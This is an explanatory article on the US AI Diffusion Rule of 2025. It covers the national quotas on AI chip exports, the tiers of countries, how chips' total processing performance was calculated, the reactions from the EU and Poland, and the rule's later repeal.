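# The US quotas on AI chip exports to about 120 countries (the AI Diffusion Rule)

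## What the United States announced, and when

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that capped how much AI computing power suppliers could ship to each of about 120 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. BIS never enforced it. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration said it would drop the rule, and BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026.

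BIS set out the plan in a press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The plan's main element was a national quota. From 2025 to 2027, exporters could obtain licenses to send each of the roughly 120 countries chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 790 million. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies estimated that this equaled nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in a Reuters report that TechCentral carried on the day of the announcement. Eighteen allies had no quota. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from receiving the chips. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and set security conditions for storing the most advanced ones.

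Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two reasons for the rule. He said in the press release that it "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". He also told reporters that it would make it hard for rivals to get around existing controls by smuggling chips or using them remotely, according to *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune. Better checks on buyers could in principle deal with smuggling, which is a problem of dishonest buyers. But keeping the largest training sites at home means limiting honest buyers too, which helps explain why the rule reached so many governments on good terms with Washington.

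### The legal dates

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, the day it was announced. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency is still collecting public comments. The official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives that effective date and was published in the Federal Register, the government's journal of regulations, on 15 January. Exporters had to comply from 15 May, 120 days after publication, which was also the deadline for comments. Shipments already on their way that day could still go through under the old terms if they arrived by 16 June, and a few of the detailed requirements did not apply until 15 January 2026. Press reports in January 2025 said the rule would take effect in 120 days, and as late as May an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign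 markets*, described it as "due to take effect Thursday", although it was already in effect.

BIS justified the four-month delay by saying that the rule put new worldwide requirements on a fast-changing industry, which needed time to study them and respond. When companies complained earlier about the sudden start of its 2022 chip controls, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The 2025 delay carried some of the same risk, since countries facing a quota could rush to buy before it applied. As one precaution, BIS announced on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that exports would count against the quotas from 13 January 2025, so a country that bought early would have had less left for later.

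Undated copies of the January 2025 news can make it look recent. One of them, Kowatek's *Biden administration puts quotas on global AI chip sales*, was still online in August 2026 and begins "On Monday", meaning 13 January 2025. Checking the regulations would not have shown that the news was old, because CustomsMobile's 26 August 2026 copy of them still contained instructions for exporters shipping to a country with a quota.

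BIS announced no new quotas in August 2026, and its *News and Updates* page lists no releases between 27 July and 16 November 2026. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported on a planned rule covering remote access, which means renting computing power in a data center abroad instead of importing the chips. Tom's Hardware summarized that article on 28 August in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

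### Why chips, and why so many

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which became known through video games. Nvidia makes most of the ones AI companies use. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights after each step, and nearly all of that work is multiplying and adding numbers.

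The amounts are hard to picture without an example. In its controls on model weights, BIS used 10^26 operations of training as the starting point for the most advanced models. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need some 3,200 years to reach that total. Fifty thousand of them, roughly one national quota, would need 23 days. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of the peak speed out of their chips, which makes it more like seven to ten weeks. (This is simple division, and it assumes that all the chips stand in one place and work on one model, which few countries would choose to do with their whole supply.)

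Training such a model requires thousands of chips, which are physical goods that a government can license and count. The other inputs, data and algorithms, are much easier to copy.

### Licenses, exceptions and chips from Taiwan

An export license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies to BIS, naming the goods and the recipient, and BIS decides according to its published review policy for that kind of good and destination. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect to receive the license unless there is a reason to refuse in that case, while a presumption of denial means the exporter should expect a refusal.

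The national quota worked through these review policies. BIS would presume approval of applications until the chips sent to a country exceeded its allocation, and after that it would turn them down. Because the quota governed only how BIS handled applications, a shipment that needed no application could fall outside it.

The AI Diffusion Rule relied heavily on license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license, as long as the exporter meets certain conditions. One, which BIS named Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies export chips to allies without individual licenses. Another covered small orders. A third, for the supply chain, let companies keep moving chips between countries while developing, making and storing them.

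BIS licensing covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. The rules on reexports and transfers matter because most advanced AI chips are made abroad. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, for example, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes it in Taiwan. BIS claims authority over such chips under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods if their makers relied on US technology, software or equipment, as all makers of advanced chips do. A chip covered by that rule needs the same permission to be sent to Brazil from Taiwan as from Texas.

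Before 2025, the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applied only to certain destinations or buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists BIS's extension of the rule to the entire world among the changes of January 2025. Without that extension, sellers could have avoided a worldwide quota by shipping chips directly from the factory in Asia.

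Foreign companies have reason to take the claim seriously. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Robert Bosch agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the goods at issue, for sending foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. The sensors were a kind used in smartphones and cars, a far less sensitive export than AI chips. BIS lists the settlement among its news releases.

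### How BIS measured computing power

AI chips differ so much in strength that a quota in units would have meant little: buyers would simply have ordered the strongest chip on sale. BIS therefore wrote the quota in total processing performance (TPP), a measure from its 2023 controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform per second at its peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the results for each unit are added together. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

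For the H100 there is a trap in the data sheet. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the version that goes into large servers, but this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. BIS leaves the shortcut out of its measure. That halves the figure to about 989 trillion operations, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

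The H100's score is usually rounded to 15,800. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same at either length. The formula multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot raise or lower a chip's score by choosing which length to quote its speed for.

Published estimates fit the value of 15,830 TPP per H100. Dividing the quota of 790 million TPP by it gives about 49,900 chips, which matches Kaushik's "nearly 50,000". The rule that replaced the quotas in November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is 758 H100s by the formula. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. A common type of server holds eight H100s, or about 126,600 TPP, so a national quota would have covered about 6,200 such servers. An exporter had to add up the TPP in each order,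 put the total on the license application and file separately for each country with a quota.

TPP measures only arithmetic speed. TechCrunch's conversion applies to Nvidia's H200 as well as the H100 because the two chips have the same peak speed, but the H200 has considerably more memory and runs large models faster. Either chip would have used up the same amount of a country's quota. Buyers would therefore have had a reason to choose chips with strengths that TPP doesn't measure, and over three years manufacturers might well have designed chips to suit those buyers.

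### What the earlier controls had left open

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule about China. It covered the chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and parts of it took effect on 7 October, the day it was released. In its 2023 successor, most of which took effect that November, BIS added many more destinations, partly to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. Exporters now needed a license for about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and for any customer anywhere with its headquarters or parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS presumed it would deny licenses for the embargoed countries, but it generally presumed approval for the others on the list and set no limit on the quantity they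 could receive.

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement from those 40 or so countries to every country in the world, with exceptions for the ones Washington trusted most. The effect would have varied by country. Exporters to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates already needed licenses, so only the ceiling was new. For Singapore and Brazil, both the license and the ceiling were new. The license requirement formally covered Japan and Britain too, but the exception for allies let their buyers keep ordering as many chips as they liked.

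## How countries were sorted into three tiers

BIS wrote a new list of favored countries and reused an old list of embargoed ones. The quotas applied to every country on neither list, and BIS never listed those countries itself. Journalists and analysts later numbered the three groups as tiers, a word the regulation itself does not use.

A new supplement to the export regulations lists the first-tier countries, which were the United States and 18 allies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the text of the list. Ten of the allies are EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight are Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

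The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS lists as Country Group D:5. It included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Haiti, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, which are not rivals in AI and are under embargo because of violence at home. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for the whole tier.

The State Department decides which countries belong in Group D:5. BIS copies the department's list into its own table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, with a note that the department's version prevails if the two differ. A country could therefore change tiers without any amendment to the AI Diffusion Rule. The State Department suspended the embargo status of Cyprus, an EU member, for a year from October 2023, and BIS then treated Cyprus as removed from the group, as it explained in *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export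 Administration Regulations* (2024). Cyprus was not in BIS's table in November 2024, so it entered 2025 in the second tier. If the suspension had lapsed, Cyprus would have been in the third tier, alongside Russia.

### Where the figure of 120 comes from

The second tier consisted of every country not placed in the first or third, which is why published counts of it differ. The figure of 120 comes from news coverage on the day of the announcement. Reuters wrote of "some 120 other countries" in *US tightens its grip on AI chip flows across the globe*, and Euronews' *Biden administration's new rules on exporting AI chips provoke industry pushback*, which drew on Associated Press reporting, also used 120. The White House gave no such number in its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

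Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* and International Intrigue's *The new rules that could upend AI* put the number of countries subject to quotas at about 150, rather than 120. Tom's Hardware's *New export regs may see Israel requiring a license* gave the figure as 120 but included China and Russia.

The second tier had more countries than the usual figure of "about 120." The United Nations has 193 members. Eighteen of them were in the first tier (the United States and all the allies except Taiwan, which is not a member), and International Intrigue counted 22 countries in the embargoed group, which leaves 153 for the second tier.

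Even then, the tier of some territories is unclear. BIS's country tables list Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten separately, although they are part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The first-tier list names only "Netherlands", so all three would presumably have been in the second tier, each with a quota far larger than it could use.

The second tier ranged from very poor countries with no large data centers to Gulf states that were spending heavily on them. It also included India, Singapore, Brazil, Mexico, Israel and Switzerland. Winter-Levy (2025) put the number of NATO members in the tier at almost two dozen in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Comparing the tier list with NATO's membership gives 19 of 32.

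### The criteria, and why the Netherlands and Belgium met them

BIS gave two criteria for the first tier in its introduction to the rule. A country's government had to have measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted to forbidden buyers or uses. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. The White House described the 18 countries in similar terms.

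The first of these can be roughly checked against a country's export laws and how well it enforces them. The second is much looser, and BIS did not describe it consistently. Later in the same introduction, when discussing model weights, BIS used the same list of countries but described the ecosystem as one that would encourage uses of AI with significant economic benefits, and left out the shared security interests. BIS published no scores and no explanation for any single country.

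BIS also drew up a new list of trusted partners for the AI Diffusion Rule instead of using two groups already in its country table, A:5 and A:6. Members of these groups get easier terms for many sensitive goods, and the 2023 chip controls had spared them. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India are in A:5, and Israel is in A:6. The new list was much shorter. It included Taiwan, which is only in A:6, but left out many countries in A:5, so BIS was not simply going by a country's existing standing in the US export control system.

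The two general criteria are the only documented reasons for the Netherlands' and Belgium's placement. Outside analysts have inferred any others. Winter-Levy sorted the 18 countries into members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, countries with key roles in making AI technology, and close NATO allies. He put the Netherlands in the second group, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The Netherlands may have been placed in the top tier because the US relies on its cooperation to control chip technology. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Dutch government has restricted sales of ASML's advanced equipment to China, partly at Washington's urging. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, names the Netherlands among five economies that control chokepoints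 in the supply chain, and concludes that US export controls depend on such allies being able to impose their own. That gives the US little reason to ration chips to the Dutch. But the study is about allies' legal powers, and isn't evidence of why BIS put the Netherlands in the top tier.

The case for including Belgium is weaker. The research center imec, in Leuven, develops production methods with ASML and the leading chipmakers, and NATO has its headquarters in Brussels. Either could explain why Belgium was in the top tier, as could a judgment that its export controls were good enough. NATO membership alone cannot have been enough, because Portugal and Luxembourg, also founding members, were given quotas. It was not required either, since Ireland was in the top tier but belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes.

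### The headquarters test

BIS considered where a buyer was located and where the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, had their headquarters. One reason BIS gave was credible public reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips could be sent without a license. If only location had counted, a company from any country could have opened an office in Amsterdam and ordered as many chips as it liked.

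Three cases show how the test would have worked.

If a Dutch company had ordered 2,000 H100s for a data center near Antwerp, the seller could have shipped them without applying for a license. The Netherlands and Belgium were both in the first tier, so the order would have qualified for the exception for listed allies, provided the buyer had no parent company outside that tier.

If a company in Shenzhen had owned the data center in Rotterdam, the exporter would have needed a license, because the exception for the first tier excluded any buyer with a parent outside it. BIS would have presumed denial because the parent was in China. Chinese-owned buyers could not use the exception for small orders either. None of this was a real change, since exporters had needed a license for Chinese-owned customers anywhere in the world since 2023.

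The hardest case is a Polish company with a data center in Germany. It could not have used the exception because its headquarters were in a second-tier country, so its supplier would have needed a license for anything beyond a small order. Two clauses of the rule overlap on that license application. BIS would presume approval because the chips were going to Germany, a first-tier country, but the application would also fall under a quota because the company was based in a second-tier country.

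There are arguments for both readings. BIS put the quota clause under a heading about "all other destinations", which suggests that the clause did not apply in Germany. It also planned to count chips against the country they were licensed to go to, and Germany had no quota. But the clause about location has no exception for Chinese-owned buyers either. If location were decisive, the Shenzhen company's data center in Rotterdam would have had a presumption of approval, which BIS plainly did not intend. That suggests that the headquarters should decide, in which case the chips in Germany would presumably have counted against Poland's quota.

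The difference would have mattered to the Polish company only once Poland's quota was full, because until then both clauses led to a presumption of approval. A Dutch company building in Warsaw would have faced the reverse overlap, with its headquarters in a first-tier country and its site in a second-tier one. BIS would have had to settle the question in guidance or case by case, but the rule did not last long enough for that.

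### What "exempt" meant in practice

The White House said in its fact sheet that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to the 18 allies, while BIS called the changes for them "minimal". Before 2025, a seller could ship an H100 to an ordinary Dutch or Belgian buyer without a license or a special promise from the buyer. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the seller could still ship without applying for a license, but only by meeting the conditions of an exception for allies called Artificial Intelligence Authorization.

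The main condition was a certificate that the buyer had to sign before the first shipment and that covered all later shipments under the exception. According to the text in AGORA, the buyer promised not to pass the chips on for any use or to any user that the export regulations prohibit. It also promised not to rent out computing power to companies from outside the first tier for training the most advanced models, or transfer the chips to anyone located or based outside the first tier. The buyer could do any of these things only with prior permission from BIS.

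The seller also had to tell the buyer the chips' export classification and state in writing, with each shipment, that it was using the exception. If the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million (about 16,000 H100s, or roughly a third of a national quota), the seller had to file the buyer's certificate with BIS. A smaller buyer, such as a Belgian university or hospital, would still have had to sign the certificate, but the companies would have kept it and BIS might never have seen it.

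The promise about transfers would have been the most noticeable change. The Netherlands and Belgium had unlimited access to chips, but their companies could not have transferred them freely, even within the European Union. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a data center that replaces its servers will often want to sell the old ones. Under the certificate, a Belgian operator could have sold its old chips to a buyer in France or Japan that also met the conditions. It would have needed US permission to sell them to a company in the Czech Republic, or even to a Czech-owned company in Belgium.

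### Ten EU members inside, seventeen outside

The first-tier list divided the EU, a single market in which goods are supposed to move between member states as they do within one country. Ten members were on the list, including the Netherlands and Belgium, and 17 were not: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

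Those 17 include every country that has joined the EU since 2004, as Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) noted in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis for the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). The other four are Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. To governments in central and eastern Europe, the list closely resembled Europe's old division between east and west.

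The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two commissioners said they were concerned about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's economic and security interest, since the EU cooperated closely with the US on security and was an economic opportunity for it rather than a risk. They had already raised the matter with the Biden administration and said they looked forward to discussing it with the next one.

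In a joint statement published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to their countries' AI industries. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) also complained that EU members and NATO allies were treated unequally.

Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, written for the China research institute MERICS, gave the example of a cloud provider with customers in Austria that might be tempted to build its data center in Germany, where it would need no license. That would have worked for a German or American provider, but because of the headquarters test, an Austrian one would have needed a license in Germany too. The rule would therefore have pulled data centers toward the ten favored EU members and put companies from the other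 17 at a disadvantage inside those ten. The Commission's phrase "and their companies" covers this second effect.

Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that his country would use less than 10 percent of its limit in 2025 and that he did not expect the limit to hold back Polish AI that year or the next, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). He worried about planning beyond that, when access would depend on decisions in Washington that he called arbitrary. The PISM analysis also raised a long-term concern, that 50,000 advanced chips would not be enough for private companies in countries like Poland to create leading models. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, said that second-tier countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence, according to Notes from Poland's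 *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

### Poland asks why, and Washington answers

Poland protested within days. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible", according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. The government later told members of parliament, in a reply published by the Sejm, the lower house, that officials had raised it with US embassy staff on 14 January. A deputy foreign minister took it up with the US ambassador the next day (Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting*, 2025). Three Polish ministries met State Department representatives on 16 January, according to another reply to parliament.

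About two months later, Standerski said that the outgoing administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's place in the second tier, according to a news agency story carried by Froggyweb. This is one side's account of private talks, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to the news agency's request for comment. It fits the published record, where BIS gave general criteria without applying them to any particular country. Standerski found the Trump administration more constructive and saw "a big chance" of Poland moving up to the first tier.

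A market source told the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist that the rule would have a very significant impact, Tom's Hardware reported. Israeli companies could need a US license for chips that engineers in Israel had helped develop. Switzerland, like Portugal, was a long-standing US partner that now had a quota, but because Switzerland is not in the EU, the Commission's protest did not cover it.

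The Biden administration's main defense of the second tier was that most buyers would hardly notice it. On a press call the day before the announcement, a senior White House official said that many countries in this group had waited a long time for licenses, even for orders as small as 64 chips, and that small orders would no longer need them (Defense One, *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies*, 2025). The White House also said in its fact sheet that governments could double their quotas by aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

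Quicker small orders were an improvement for the Gulf states, which had needed licenses since 2023, but not for Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, where ordinary buyers had needed no license. Doubling the quota would have let these countries buy more chips, but they would have stayed in the second tier, and the headquarters test would still have applied to their companies abroad. Neither offer addressed the splitting of the EU's single market between tiers.

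Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hoped the Trump administration would make full use of the 120-day public comment period, and she fully expected that it might change the rule as a result, according to Export Compliance Daily. In February 2025, Poland's digital ministry planned to continue talks with Washington until the comment period ended in mid-May, Polskie Radio (2025) reported.

By August 2025 the United States had stopped dividing EU countries between tiers, and it published a joint statement on trade with the EU. According to the South China Morning Post, the EU said in the statement that it would buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips, a target for the bloc as a whole. The Commission had asked in January for purchases without limits. The EU also said it would adopt US security standards to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", the kind of safeguards that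 BIS had made its first criterion for the list of allies.

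## How the national quota was counted

Each second-tier country's quota was a threshold in BIS's licensing policy, and the country's government did not allocate it. From 2025 to 2027, BIS would presume approval of applications up to a total of 790 million TPP. The regulation's text, which AGORA reproduces, does not divide this total by year, so a country could have used up its quota in the first few months and had nothing left until 2028.

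For applications above the quota, BIS adopted a "policy of denial". As written, this is stricter than the "presumption of denial" for China, which leaves room for exceptions, though ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the policy above the quota as a presumption of denial too. BIS probably wanted a fixed limit that officials could not keep raising one application at a time, since it is unlikely to have thought an extra shipment to Portugal more dangerous than one to China.

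### From purchase order to running total

Suppose a Brazilian cloud company had ordered 4,000 H100s. Its supplier would have applied to BIS for a license, stated the order's combined TPP (about 63 million) and attached the purchase order or an equivalent contract. The contract could be conditional on license approval, but it had to be for an actual sale. BIS would generally have licensed no more than the quantity ordered, and would have added 63 million TPP, or 8 percent of the quota, to Brazil's total. The supplier would normally have had one year to ship the chips, instead of the usual four for export licenses.

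When supply is limited, buyers have reason to apply early and for more than they need. The purchase order and the one-year limit would have made that harder. But BIS did not explain what would happen to the TPP on a license that expired before the supplier shipped anything. Because BIS planned to add up the chips it licensed, a canceled order might have taken up part of Brazil's quota until the end of 2027.

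BIS also set no rules for dividing a quota among a country's buyers, so in effect it was first come, first served. A single company with a large enough order could have used the whole quota, and the country's government had no formal say in who got the licenses.

BIS set up a "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its web page for the rule so that sellers could see how much of a quota was left. The dashboard was last updated on 15 January 2025, according to that page.

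Chips exported before 2025 did not count. BIS's introduction to the rule said it would count exports from 13 January 2025, but the web page said from 1 January. A larger problem was that the running total consisted of licensed chips, and until 15 May sellers needed no license to supply an ordinary buyer in Brazil or India. A seller could have shipped thousands of chips to São Paulo in April without a license. BIS meant to count such shipments but did not explain how it would find out about them, so starting the count early was a weak precaution against a rush of orders.

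A country's total would also have excluded small orders and chips for data center operators with special approval. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that it would have excluded weaker chips too, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay below an earlier US limit. A country that had used up its quota could still have bought H20s.

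### Installed chips or licensed chips

BIS described the quota in two inconsistent ways. It called the 790 million TPP a "cumulative installed base", which normally means the equipment in place at a given time. But in the next sentence of the regulation, it planned to measure each country's progress by adding up the TPP licensed since the start of 2025. The dashboard was to show both, with a country's "installed base" allocation next to its TPP "licensed to date".

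The gap between the number of chips licensed and the number installed would have grown as chips broke down or changed hands. Suppose BIS had licensed 50,000 H100s for Malaysia, filling its quota, and 3,000 of them had failed by 2027. Buyers in Malaysia could have replaced the 3,000 if BIS counted installed chips, but they would have had to wait if it counted licenses, because the quota would still have been full.

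BIS favored the first of these readings in its introduction to the rule, where it wrote that chips would no longer count after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The regulation's paragraph on national quotas has no such sentence, although the paragraph on approved data center operators has a similar one. BIS also wrote in the introduction that it would add up the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", but the regulation uses a single running total that starts in 2025.

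When a regulation and its introduction conflict, the regulation generally prevails, which favors counting licenses. That would also have been the only practical method. Approved operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, including any losses, but ordinary license holders did not, so BIS would have had no regular way to learn that one of their chips in Malaysia, for example, had failed.

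Counting installed chips could have undermined the rule's purpose. Under the wording of the introduction, if a buyer had sold 1,000 chips to a smuggler, those chips would no longer have counted toward the country's total, and the country could have imported 1,000 more. BIS would presumably have refused to apply the wording that way, but it didn't write an exception.

Law firms' advice to exporters did not settle whether the quota applied to chips still installed or to all chips exported. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* described the quota as "calculated on a cumulative installed basis". Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export* (2025) said that exports would generally count against the quota, but that it was "unclear" how BIS would put the rule's various caps into practice. The difference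 would have mattered little in 2025, since nearly all the licensed chips would have been new. By 2027 it could have decided whether a country that had used up its quota was able to replace worn-out equipment.

### How many chips a quota would have bought

A quota equaled about 50,000 H100s. In *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Barath Harithas of CSIS also converted the quota into counts of two newer Nvidia chips. The table's single-quota counts come from that paper, and the other columns are calculated from those counts by division and doubling.

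| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips in one quota | Chips in a doubled quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 49,901 | about 99,800 |
| B200 | about 35,900 | 21,987 | about 44,000 |
| GB300 | about 59,900 | 13,192 | about 26,400 |

Harithas took the newer chips' performance from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) analyzed the rule two days after its announcement. The B200 figure can be checked against the speed Harithas gives elsewhere for the best chips in Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B200. That speed is 2,250 trillion operations a second, which at 16 bits makes 36,000 TPP.

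Harithas presented the falling chip counts as a shrinking quota. Assuming that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, he estimated that by 2027 a country could have bought only about 6,400 of the chips current that year. But the number of chips is a poor guide to the quota's size. By BIS's measure, 13,192 GB300s have the same computing power as 49,901 H100s, and a data center needs less space and electricity to run the GB300s. Harithas also put the quota at roughly double the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That figure is the ratio of the chip counts, but an A100 scores only about 5,000 TPP, so a full quota would have had more than six times the computing power of that cluster.

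Still, Harithas was right that the quota would have become tighter, for reasons that the chip counts don't show. One is that BIS scored chips that work at several bit lengths by their highest result. The GB300 scores about 60,000 TPP because it can do about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers it does about 5,000 trillion, which would score only 40,000 TPP. In 2025 developers used 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, and trained most large models at 8 or 16 bits. A quota used on GB300s would therefore have provided about a third less computing power for training than one used on H100s.

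The other reason is that the leading companies' data centers were growing while the quota stayed fixed. BIS expected this growth, and in the same rule it set a separate limit on the chips each approved operator could install in a country, which was to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS based those figures on how fast it expected the largest training clusters to grow, and kept them about a year behind the most advanced clusters. A national quota was a quarter larger than one approved operator's limit at the start of 2025, but would have been less than a sixth of that limit by 2027.

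BIS wrote that buyers under the quota would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". That limit is plausible for 2027, but it was less certain in 2025, when a country that put its full quota in one place could have reached 10^26 operations, BIS's threshold for the most advanced models, in two or three months. This was unlikely because different buyers would normally have split the chips and used them for many purposes, although BIS did not require them to.

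### Doubling the quota

A government could ask for a larger quota. If it gave the United States satisfactory assurances that it would protect advanced chips in line with US security interests, BIS could raise the quota by up to 100 percent, to 1,580 million TPP (about 100,000 H100s), and would then add the country to a published list. That list is empty in AGORA's copy of the rule. No government had qualified when BIS issued the rule, including that of the United Arab Emirates, which Harithas notes had already signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States.

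The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks and could open them on their own initiative. A company could also prompt talks. If a supplier wanted a license that would take a country over its quota, it was supposed to say so in its application and name the foreign officials BIS should contact.

That procedure would have given companies with big projects a reason to lobby their governments, which was probably one of its aims. But BIS didn't list the assurances it wanted or set itself a deadline to answer. The White House had mentioned export controls, clean energy and technology security only in general terms. A government could have changed its laws and still not known how much of the 100 percent it would get.

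Doubling the quota was also a modest reward by the rule's own standards. A country's doubled quota for three years was almost exactly the amount BIS would let a single approved operator install in one country by the end of 2025.

### The same quota for India and Malta

Every second-tier country had the same quota, whatever its size. The table compares three of them, using rounded population and GDP figures for 2024 and Harithas's estimate that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion.

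| Country | Population | People per H100 in the quota | Cost of the quota as a share of annual GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 29,000 | 0.03% |
| Switzerland | 9 million | 180 | 0.1% |
| Malta | 560,000 | 11 | 5% |

The quota did not limit Malta in practice, because the country would have had to spend 5% of a year's national income on chips to reach it. Switzerland, with its banks, drug companies and technical universities, could conceivably have used up its quota. In India, a single large company could have used up the country's quota.

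Counting by country also favored regions with many small states. The 17 EU members in the second tier, with about 130 million people, would have had 17 quotas, enough for 850,000 H100s, while India, with eleven times as many people, would have had one. Companies could have exploited this to some extent by spreading data centers across the Malaysian state of Johor, Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam, which are close together, and drawing on three quotas. But BIS did not let governments transfer unused quota to other countries. Around 150 quotas would have covered about 7.5 million H100s in total, most of them for countries that would never have ordered them.

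A single allocation for every country would have been simpler to administer than 150 different ones, and officials would not have had to argue with each government about what its economy deserved. ArentFox Schiff thought that giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allocation would be "a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS", but it is hard to see why the uniformity itself would have caused compliance problems. The difficulty for exporters would have come from how the quota was counted.

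Oracle's *America Last Relegating US National Security to Leading from Behind* (2025) called the rule "an arbitrary set of market allocations seemingly picked from thin air". Oracle had money at stake because it was planning large data centers in Malaysia, but the published record gives it some support on the national quota. BIS said that it had analyzed the growth of training clusters to set the limits for approved operators, but it gave no such account of the national quota of 790 million. That number is exactly 50,000 times 15,800, so BIS may have started from a round number of H100s.

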